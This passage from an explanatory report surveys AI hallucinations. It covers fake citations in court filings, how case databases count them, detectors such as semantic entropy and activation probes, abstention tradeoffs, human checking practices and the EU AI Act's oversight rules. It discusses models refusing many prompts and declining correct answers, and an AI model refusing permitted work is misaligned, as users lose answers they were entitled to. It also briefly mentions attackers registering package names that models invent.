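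Lawyers also have a reason to blame misplaced trust in software, since it sounds better than indifference. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, decided in New York in April 2026, a lawyer acknowledged that eleven citations were inaccurate but told the court that she usually checked case names and docket numbers by hand. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes the judge as replying that any claim to have done so in this case was "obviously false", because a manual check would have exposed the fakes instantly. The lawyer never explained where the fake citations came from, and the judge fined her $2,500.

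Other lawyers have offered even less explanation. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) describes a Nebraska lawyer who denied using AI and told the state's supreme court that he had uploaded a working draft by mistake. The justices were not convinced and referred him for discipline. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a federal appeals court found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact, and asked two lawyers whether they had used AI and how they had checked their citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees* (2026) reports that they called the order void and did not answer. The court fined them $15,000 each. Their defiance does not show why the fake citations got into the briefs.

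Published opinions probably make bad faith look more common than it is. A lawyer who admits a mistake and withdraws the filing gives the judge little to write about, while Feldman's evasions led to a 33-page opinion. Judges also don't need to identify automation bias to decide these cases, because the main question is whether the lawyer read the cited decisions, not whether trust, haste or thrift kept the lawyer from reading them.

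Charlotin told KIOS that the problem arises because AI is "just too good — but not perfect", an explanation close to automation bias. It fits the experiments on reliable aids, but testing it on lawyers would require a record of how often the software had been right before they stopped checking, which none of these cases provides.

### What the number of recorded cases measures

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started his database in April 2025 because he had found little data on how common such errors were. It held about 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

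The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. He leaves out mere allegations, and he can't include fabrications that nobody noticed. If MacMull had missed the errors in Feldman's brief and the judge had too, the case would not be there. The number of recorded cases is roughly a product of four quantities:

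recorded cases = filings × share with fabrications × share caught × share that a court writes about

Suppose, with invented numbers, that courts receive a million filings in a year and 2,000 of them contain fabrications. If judges and lawyers catch a fifth of those, and courts discuss half of the caught filings in writing, the database gains 200 cases. The next year, only 1,500 filings contain fabrications, but judges and lawyers check more carefully and catch two-fifths of them. If courts still write about half of those caught, the database gains 300 cases. The recorded number has risen by half although the number of bad filings has fallen by a quarter.

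Some courts seem to be checking references more than they used to. Droit-inc reports that Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, said in August 2026 that filings by people without lawyers had become better written but contained more fictitious references. Courts now have to verify references one by one.

The database also can't show how common fabrications are without the number of filings that used AI and the number of fabrications that went unnoticed. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered", which may be right given how many papers people file in court. The missing numbers also limit comparisons between groups. Lee warns that his figures don't establish who makes more errors, and that an entry in his collection doesn't prove that anyone used AI.

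The number of recorded cases has recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, also reports declines in the second and third quarters.

Some of this fall may be due to a delay in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, so if the quarters refer to decision dates, the other 944 of the 2,334 cases were decided before 2026. The database held only about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found about 230 of the older ones later, an increase of about a third. The same increase would raise the third quarter of 2026 from 376 cases to about 500. The actual increase will probably be smaller, because he had already had nearly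 two months to find those cases. The earlier quarters may grow as well. The fourth-quarter figure is the least reliable, since the quarter was only about half over.

National collections show no such fall. The Canadian one, run by Courtready.ca, recorded 8 decisions from 2024, 104 from 2025 and 146 from 2026 up to 24 September. By 4 November its total had reached 284. One of its founders has said the recorded cases are probably a small part of the total. Lee knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and had 100 entries by October 2026, although he had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by then. The growth may come from older cases being added late or from closer checking, so it doesn't prove that fabrication is becoming more common in either country.

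The kinds of error in these collections also depend on what courts can easily detect. Of the 284 Canadian decisions, 230 involved citations of cases that did not exist, the easiest error to expose. In *Jimenez-Fogarty*, the judge deliberately counted only citations that were completely made up. He left out citations of real decisions on the right topic whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterised, although he called them grossly misleading. A lawyer whose software supplies only real cases could still file many such citations.

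## Software that detects or prevents fabrication

A program can look for signs of fabrication without knowing the right answer. It can ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, because a model with no sound basis for an answer may give a different one each time.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues measure this disagreement with semantic entropy. The procedure has four steps:

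1. Put the same question to the model about ten times, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do when the question asks for France's capital. A language model makes this judgement. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and an answer that matches none starts a new group.
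3. Work out the share p of the answers in each group, and compute −Σ p ln p over the groups.
4. Flag the question if the result is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question ten times. Six answers give G12C, three give G12D and one names a different protein, EGFR. The semantic entropy, in units called nats, is:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

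The table compares this with other possible results.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All G12C (right) | 0 |
| All G12D (wrong) | 0 |
| Six G12C, three G12D, one EGFR | 0.90 |
| Ten different targets | 2.30 |

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers get the same score as ten identical right ones. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation. A high score also doesn't show which answer is wrong. If ten answers split 6/3/1 by meaning, the software would probably flag the question even if the user had received the right answer.

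Grouping by meaning keeps the software from counting ten phrasings of one answer as ten answers, but it can still separate answers that agree. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer.

The calculation above is the discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights each answer by its token probabilities and performs about equally well.

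Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school mathematics. They withheld the source passages that came with some questions because the models made too few errors when given them. Semantic entropy averaged an AUC of 0.79 for telling wrong answers from right ones. Three alternatives scored between 0.69 and 0.70: entropy over exact wordings, the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true, and a classifier trained on its internal state.

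They also applied the method to 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. The software split each biography into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. It did not regenerate whole biographies because the new versions would mostly have differed in which topics they covered and in what order. The method also worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claims were true.

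A later comparison is much less favourable than those 2024 results. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On question answering, semantic entropy had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.66. Perplexity, which uses the token probabilities of a single answer, scored 0.67 to 0.76 with a fraction of the computation. This isn't a direct replication, because Li and colleagues drew five samples rather than ten and included multiple-choice questions and questions with a source passage.

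*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) suggests another reason for weak results. Models tuned to follow instructions may give answers that vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues' models were also tuned this way, so the tuning can't explain the whole difference.

### Errors that do not vary, and cheaper variants

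In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats consistently. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most probable answer and 15 random samples all gave the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Scores below 0.5 are worse than guessing, and they occur because identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, while right answers sometimes vary.

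On a set of science questions, varying errors were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so. If this also holds for current models, improving them mainly removes the errors that semantic entropy can detect, and a larger share of the remaining errors will have low scores.

A second model may help with these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This overlap is far lower than the 60% agreement on wrong multiple-choice answers described earlier, probably because a free-form question has many more possible wrong answers and both models had to repeat the same one every time.

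Other researchers have tried to estimate semantic entropy with fewer samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a method that achieves the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, correct for the tendency of small samples to underestimate entropy. If a model were equally likely to give any of ten answers with different meanings, the true entropy would be 2.30. Ten samples would on average include only six or seven of those answers, and even seven answers can't give an entropy above 1.95. The correction estimates how many meanings the sample missed.

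*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* lets an answer belong to several groups to different degrees, which should help with pairs of answers such as "1998" and "1 October 1998". None of these refinements can detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.

### Detectors that read activations

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by predicting semantic entropy from the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally while processing text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. In its simplest form, it gives each token a score:

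score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at that token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The calculation takes very little compute compared with generating the token, so software can highlight a suspicious name while the model is still writing.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise fabricated names, dates and citations. They had models write long, detailed answers, then used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to label each detail as supported or not. Their best probe for Llama 3.3 70B, whose training also slightly adjusted the model, had an AUC of 0.90 on long answers, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted for such answers. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported details, it caught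 72% of fabricated ones. On medical questions unlike its training data, it caught 71%.

Suppose a report contains 100 such details and 10 are fabricated. A probe that catches 70% of fabricated details and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones would flag 7 fabricated details and 9 genuine ones. The reader would have 16 details to check instead of 100, but 3 of the 84 unflagged details would still be fabricated.

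Claude's labels were imperfect, which makes the measured rates less certain. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 labels. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as unsupported. The probes are also designed to detect invented details rather than false relations between real ones. They may miss a citation of a real court decision for something it never held, because the citation may contain no invented name or date.

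Users of a commercial model usually can't see its activations. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, adds that repeated sampling is often impractical in deployed systems, which leaves a detector with only the question and the answer. It can convert both into embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together for texts on similar subjects. But "Sydney" and "Canberra" have similar embeddings as answers to a question about Australia's capital. Marín argues that embeddings therefore can't distinguish a right answer from a similarly worded wrong one, and convincing fabrications are usually worded like right answers.

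A more promising option is to have a small open model read the finished text and probe its activations instead. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC when the text came from another model. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) describes a detector built this way. Results were similar for all seven reading models tested, although the largest was 18 times the size of the smallest.

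Reading a model's activations doesn't always help much, though. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven older or smaller models. In all six with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output identified errors better than probes did. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had learned corrected none of the errors. This is compatible with the results of Ferrando and colleagues, who changed whether a model answered or declined, because it may be possible to suppress a guess even when the model has no right answer to replace it with.

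In Li and colleagues' comparison, the highest scores usually came from detectors that read activations, but others of this kind did little better than chance. The ranking also changed with the task and the model, so a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence of how a detector will perform elsewhere.

### Fourteen methods and the errors they missed

Kim and colleagues evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using their own distinction between confabulations and semantic illusions. They reused the two small open models and short factual questions from their re-elicitation test, and the models had to answer from memory.

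As described earlier, inviting the models to say "I don't know" reduced confabulations from 36% to 4% of the questions they failed. On average, seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 50.4% of the confabulations that remained, compared with 34.2% of the confabulations under the original labels. Miss rates varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points.

The detectors received only the original question in both cases, so the invitation changed which errors counted as confabulations but not the detectors' input. It removed the cases in which the model could express doubt, leaving those with the least uncertainty to detect.

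Kim and colleagues also object that the detectors flag "expressed uncertainty" more often than confabulations. They regard this as a failure because a reader who sees doubt in an answer has already been warned. But some of these questions, in their original wording, produced a confident false answer, and flagging that answer would be useful.

Among uncertainty-based methods, those that read activations detected confabulations best. This fits Tan and colleagues' results, in which probes scored 0.69 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors while semantic entropy did no better than chance. Activations seem to contain some evidence of these errors that doesn't appear in the answers.

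Correction was harder than detection. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Three methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they flagged. Outside knowledge helps only if it includes the fact that the model lacks.

These percentages may not apply to current leading models. Models with 8 and 12 billion parameters retain fewer facts than much larger ones, and their developers may have trained them to express doubt differently. Commercial assistants can also search the web, which this test excluded. Tan and colleagues found persistent errors in models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the blind spot is probably not limited to small models, but its size in the largest ones is unknown.

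### Retrieval and citation checking

The most common way to supply a language model with outside knowledge is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model answers, software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. If the software also copies references from the collection's index instead of letting the model write them, every reference will lead to a real document.

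A retrieved document may still not support the claim. The search can return a passage on the wrong point, or the model can misread the right passage or add a claim from memory next to a genuine reference. In Li and colleagues' comparison, semantic entropy scored 0.51 to 0.61 on answers written from retrieved passages. This may be because every sample uses the same passages, so the same misreading can recur. The best detector scored 0.84 with one model but only 0.63 and 0.65 with two others.

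Software can also check citations after the model has written them. It can look up each source in a database, search the source for any quoted words and test whether it supports the claim. The lookup is quick and reliable if the database is complete. A lookup before filing could have exposed the nonexistent cases that dominate the Canadian collection, but not the real cases that the filings misdescribed.

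Models also recommend software packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) analysed nearly 40,000 replies from each of five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. The best model tested in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.6%, so programmers using newer models still need to check that a package exists. That check isn't a complete defence, because an attacker could publish malicious software under a name that models often invent, and the package would then pass.

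Testing whether a source supports a claim is much harder. The usual approach is to test whether a passage from the source entails the claim. Marín cites a balanced accuracy of 74% to 77% for a 2024 system from the company Vectara. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported text, so the system's error rates on the two averaged about a quarter.

Newer general-purpose models may be better at such checks. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers. Experts had found hallucinations in 20 of the reviews. A Qwen model trained for the task flagged all 20, along with 252 reviews in which the experts had found none. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 17 of the 20 and about three others, a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. An editor using Claude would therefore read about 20 reviews instead of 272, but would miss three known cases. Twenty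 cases are too few to estimate either model's catch rate precisely.

The Feldman and Roc Nation disputes suggest that legal citation tools can miss false citations and flag genuine ones. Court cases can't supply an error rate, though, because nobody counts the filings that these tools checked correctly.

### The cost of declining to answer

A system can also prevent a false answer by declining to answer. Developers can add a penalty for wrong answers, like the one Kalai and colleagues propose, to the reward in post-training, which should teach the model to decline when it isn't sure enough. A detector can have a similar effect without retraining by stopping the reply when its fabrication score gets too high.

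Obeso and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.3 70B on SimpleQA. Without the detector, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. As they lowered the threshold for stopping, the remaining answers were more often right. But reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones, a tradeoff they consider impractical.

False alarms add up in longer replies. Suppose a reply contains ten correct details, and the detector has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one. It will flag at least one detail in about 65% of such replies (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Stopping at the first flag would therefore block most error-free replies of this length. Highlighting the flagged details would at least leave the rest of the reply usable.

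OpenAI's comparison of two small models suggests that a model can decline many more questions without losing many right answers, provided that its confidence is reliably higher when its answer would be right. The newer model abstained far more often than the older one, but its share of right answers was only 2 percentage points lower. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training for abstention.

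When a model refuses to answer, people have to look elsewhere, and refusals can make the model look more reliable than it is. In the package study, GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of the prompts. It had the lowest share of replies with an invented package, 2.15%, which rises to about 3.1% if the refused prompts are left out. But it had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned, so a programmer is no safer when it does answer.

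Training a model to abstain also can't remove every confabulation. A model can decline to answer when its internal state distinguishes a guess from knowledge, but for some errors, that state looks like knowledge. In Kim and colleagues' test, some errors persisted after an explicit invitation to say "I don't know". Stronger training might reduce them, but it would probably also make the model decline some questions it would have answered correctly.

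### Trust in what the detector does not flag

A detector is also an automated aid, and people may rely on it too much. If it misses a fabrication and the reader therefore doesn't check, the reader makes an omission error.

*HALT* (2026), which describes a detector based on token probabilities, warns that users may treat a low score as a guarantee. It advises people in safety-critical work to review flagged and unflagged output alike. That is safe, but it loses most of the time savings a detector could provide. In the example of 100 details, 3.6% of the unflagged details were false, compared with 10% of all details in the report, so checking the unflagged ones somewhat less would be reasonable.

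People who stop checking the answers a detector doesn't flag could miss more errors than they would without a detector. In the earlier example, people who checked 80% of a model's answers and found 90% of the errors in them missed 28 errors out of 100. If a detector flags 70 of those 100 errors and people check everything it flags, they miss about 15 errors if they also keep checking 80% of the unflagged answers, but 37 if they check only the flagged ones. The detector would have to flag more than 80% of the errors before people who check only flagged answers miss fewer errors than people without a detector. These numbers are invented, but Obeso and colleagues measured a detection rate close to 70% on long answers.

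No published experiment appears to test whether people trust a false statement more when a hallucination detector leaves it unflagged. *HALT* refers to a documented tendency to over-trust automated quality signals but doesn't measure it in its own users. The closest comparison in the earlier evidence is Skitka's flight simulator study, in which people with the aid missed far more unannounced events than people without it. However, reading text is a different task, and those participants also had to steer a simulated aircraft. A direct test would show people the same false statements with and without a detector that misses them, and record how often they look for another source.

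Software can also give readers evidence so they can judge an answer themselves. In the experiment reported in *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), web search results helped participants detect a model's hallucinations. But people who saw the results also rated the system lower than people who didn't, partly because they learned that its answers were inaccurate. Adding such a feature may therefore leave a company's users better informed but less satisfied. The participants had no particular need for a right answer, and people who do need one may value the feature more.

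## Working practices and rules that make people check

A detector's flag helps only if someone acts on it, and many answers reach readers unflagged. Employers, designers and courts have therefore tried to change what people do with the answers they get.

### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning signal for doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 doctors, all trained in using AI, each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a percentage with a coloured light.

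Doctors who had these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. If the score weights all six cases equally and the signals made no difference on the three sound recommendations, the gain on the three flawed ones was about 15 points. If the signals also led doctors to reject some good advice, the gain on the flawed cases was larger still, but the average doesn't show the loss on the sound ones.

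According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange in between. For example, if the benchmark accuracy is 80% and the ratings are 95%, 95% and 60%, the average is 83% and the light is orange, despite the one low rating. Green should seldom appear beside a wrong answer, because all three ratings must be 100%. But if most cases come out orange, the doctor learns little from the colour.

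The light can be wrong in two ways. A red light on good advice takes up the doctor's time and may talk her out of a correct diagnosis. An orange or green light on bad advice may reassure her, leaving her to overcome both the model's error and the signal's. The second mistake is probably more common in practice than in the trial, where the researchers wrote the errors themselves and the three models had no particular reason to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 may well make it too, and the other two models may agree, since frontier models tend to make the same mistakes. To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare doctors who see flawed recommendations with a green light to doctors who see them with no light.

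The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it can't show which of them helped. The benchmark figure looks like the weaker part. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a typical benchmark score would have overstated their reliability. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a controlled study of 272 people that compared five ways of telling users how well an AI performs. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve users' decisions. Showing how it had performed on similar earlier cases improved them, especially when the AI was wrong but confident.

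A lawyer asking about an obscure judge needs to know how often the model is right about obscure judges rather than overall. Few users have this figure, because someone must first check many similar answers and record the results.

The people in Wang's study made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better. Wang concludes that people learn how far to trust a system from seeing its results rather than from explanations.

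### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. In medicine, it may be a checklist or a pause to rule out another diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions.

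The first forcing design hid the AI's suggestion until the participant clicked a button. The second made participants answer before seeing the suggestion, then let them revise. The third withheld the suggestion for 30 seconds while displaying a message that the AI was processing the image. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. Another group worked without AI.

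The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle column follows from the other two and is approximate.

| | AI wrong | AI right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. It recovered less than half of the accuracy they had lost to bad advice, and people without AI still did far better on those questions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

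Forcing also seems to make people reject some good advice. It raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. The 5-point drop may be due to chance, as overall accuracy hardly differed. Taken at face value, these figures mean that forcing raises average accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than about 21% of questions. If the AI were wrong on 5%, forcing would lower average accuracy by nearly 4 points. It would still be worth using where a wrong answer does far more damage than a missed right one, as with drug doses, but not on every routine question.

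Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the most effective designs least. Across all participants, those who preferred and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. On average, though, people found the forcing designs significantly more complex but did not rate them significantly lower for trust or preference.

People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more on the harder measure, which also required the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%. Other participants' rate rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. On the easier measure in the table, both groups improved by similar amounts.

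Forcing people to check does not work in every setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Having to judge a case first may help little if a person has no sound way to judge it.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, applied the idea to longer text from a language model. Their 214 participants reviewed five plans by GPT-4o, each with the draft that followed from it, such as a summary of a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, for example a missing step. After a first look, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second said how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did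 neither.

The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work feel harder. They also led more people to revise their view of whether the draft was ready, though the effect was small (0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1). Doing both exercises was no improvement and may have been worse. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so users' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a safeguard.

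These errors were faults in a plan, which a reader could find by thinking about the task, but thinking about an invented court decision won't reveal that it doesn't exist. Forcing people to take an extra step probably helps them catch fabrications mainly when that step is a search outside the model.

### Wording that expresses doubt

A model's answers can also express uncertainty in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. People still followed some of the wrong answers.

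In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, stating the AI's confidence as a percentage made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone. How confidence is phrased may therefore matter, but the tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

Hedges help only if they appear mostly on wrong answers. If a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them false, and hedges on 120 of the false ones and 80 of the true ones, then 60% of the hedged answers are false, compared with 10% of the rest. A reader who checks only the hedged answers checks a fifth of the total and sees 60% of the errors. If the model hedges on half of the true answers and half of the false ones, a hedged answer is no more likely to be false than any other. The standing notice under a chat window that AI can make mistakes has the same defect, because it appears with every answer.

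Even well-placed hedges don't flag the errors that a model makes with full confidence. They may also do harm if readers come to assume that any statement without a hedge has been checked.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations have a mixed record. They did not protect people from wrong suggestions in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in medicine they sometimes raise trust in wrong recommendations.

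Five studies with 731 participants in total, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A route drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall, but a paragraph on why a court would probably have ruled a certain way is hard to check because the reader has to do the legal research.

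For a factual claim, the most useful explanation is therefore a pointer to the evidence. Suppose a claim is wrong 2% of the time, a check finds 90% of errors, and an uncaught error wastes five hours. By the inequality given earlier, a check is then worth making if it takes less than 5.4 minutes. Reading a whole paper for half an hour takes too long, but opening it at a stated page and comparing one sentence takes only about a minute. The reader has to open the paper itself, because the model may have invented the passage it quotes as well as the claim.

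### Warnings, training and incentives

General advice to be careful has the weakest support. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had been trained to judge a model's output, but planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect without eliminating it. Specific training has worked better. Skitka's participants followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about commission errors, while showing the word "Verify" on the screen had no detectable effect. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on clinical decision-making in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than education beforehand did.

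Liu and Gao found something similar when they tried to make language models rely less on a code-analysis tool. Changing the instructions did not reliably help, and the best change failed when they repeated the test on new code. Checking each of the tool's claims in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the tool gave false assurances. A second model gained about half as much, which could be chance. These results come from models rather than people, but they support making verification a separate step.

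In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment with immediate feedback made people better at rejecting wrong answers. At work, feedback on errors is slow, and paying for accurate results gives people less reason to check as the model improves. An employer can address both problems by planting errors. If a manager puts 20 known errors into a month's drafts and reviewers catch 14, she can estimate that they catch about 70% of errors, even if the model rarely makes them. She can also reward reviewers for each planted error they find. Airport security uses this method, with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of bags.

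Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 14, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. The planted errors must also resemble the model's own, and someone has to remove any that reviewers miss before the draft goes out.

### A checking protocol for one document

The steps below combine these findings. Researchers have tested some of the steps but not the whole sequence. The example is a fictional hospital briefing, drafted by a model, that recommends posters to increase hand-washing. It has 20 checkable claims, eight cited sources and three quotations.

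1. **Write down what the briefing should cover before opening the draft.** The reviewer notes the main questions and her own provisional answer. This is the only step that can reveal an omission, since all the others start from what the model wrote.
2. **List the checkable claims.** These are names, dates, numbers, quotations, citations and statements about what a source found. She marks the ones that would change the recommendation or could harm someone if false. In this briefing there are four.
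3. **Confirm that every source exists.** She finds each one in a library catalogue or on the publisher's site and compares author, title, year and journal. Asking the model whether the source is real doesn't count. At two minutes each, the eight sources take 16 minutes.
4. **Find every quotation in the original.** At five minutes each, the three take 15 minutes.
5. **Read the source for each of the four marked claims and decide whether it supports the claim.** This takes about half an hour each, or two hours.
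6. **Sample the other 16 claims.** She picks four at random, because picking the ones that look doubtful would miss the convincing errors. These take another two hours. If one is false, she checks the other 12 too.
7. **Record each check.** The log gives the claim, the source opened, the page, the result, the date and the name of the person who looked.

The total is about four and a half hours, compared with ten and a half for reading a source for every claim. If a person could write the briefing from the sources in three hours, drafting it with the model wastes time.

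If two of the 16 lower-stakes claims are false, a sample of four has only a 45% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of eight has a 77% chance. The reviewer therefore accepts some risk of error in the claims that matter least, and she should check a larger sample if a small error would embarrass the hospital.

The log prevents the confusion at the Illinois law firm, where several people read a filing and none of them looked up the cases. A second reviewer can start with the claims nobody has opened. After a few dozen documents, reviewers can also see from the log how often the model is wrong on each kind of claim, the kind of local record that helped the people in Wang's study.

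However, a list can make people stop too early. When Liu and Gao gave a model facts about computer code as a checklist, it judged five or six of 30 pairs of programs correctly, compared with 11 when it received the same facts without a checklist. It also declared more of the programs safe after working through the list. People may do the same, so whoever signs the document should still read it from start to finish.

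### Laws and standards

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls "automation bias".

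These duties have not started. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Most of the fabrications described earlier would fall outside Article 14. The Act's high-risk list does not include a lawyer's use of a general chatbot to write a brief, or a consultant's use of one to write a report. It does include systems meant to help judges research and interpret the law, which would cover a tool like the one behind the Mississippi order if a European court used it.

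The duty to remain aware of automation bias is also close to a general warning, and warnings have done little in experiments. Article 14 is more concrete about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In most uses, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Keeping the checks separate matters, since Skitka's two-person crews shared a screen and did no better than individuals.

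NIST's Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use these systems, suggests verifying sources and citations in the output before release and during later monitoring. It also suggests that organisations avoid judging a system from anecdotes and track how people and the system perform together. This tracking could supply the missing figures on how often people check.

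### Court rules

Long before ChatGPT, American federal courts had a rule that covers false citations. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The rule applies whether the lawyer, a trainee or a program wrote the text.

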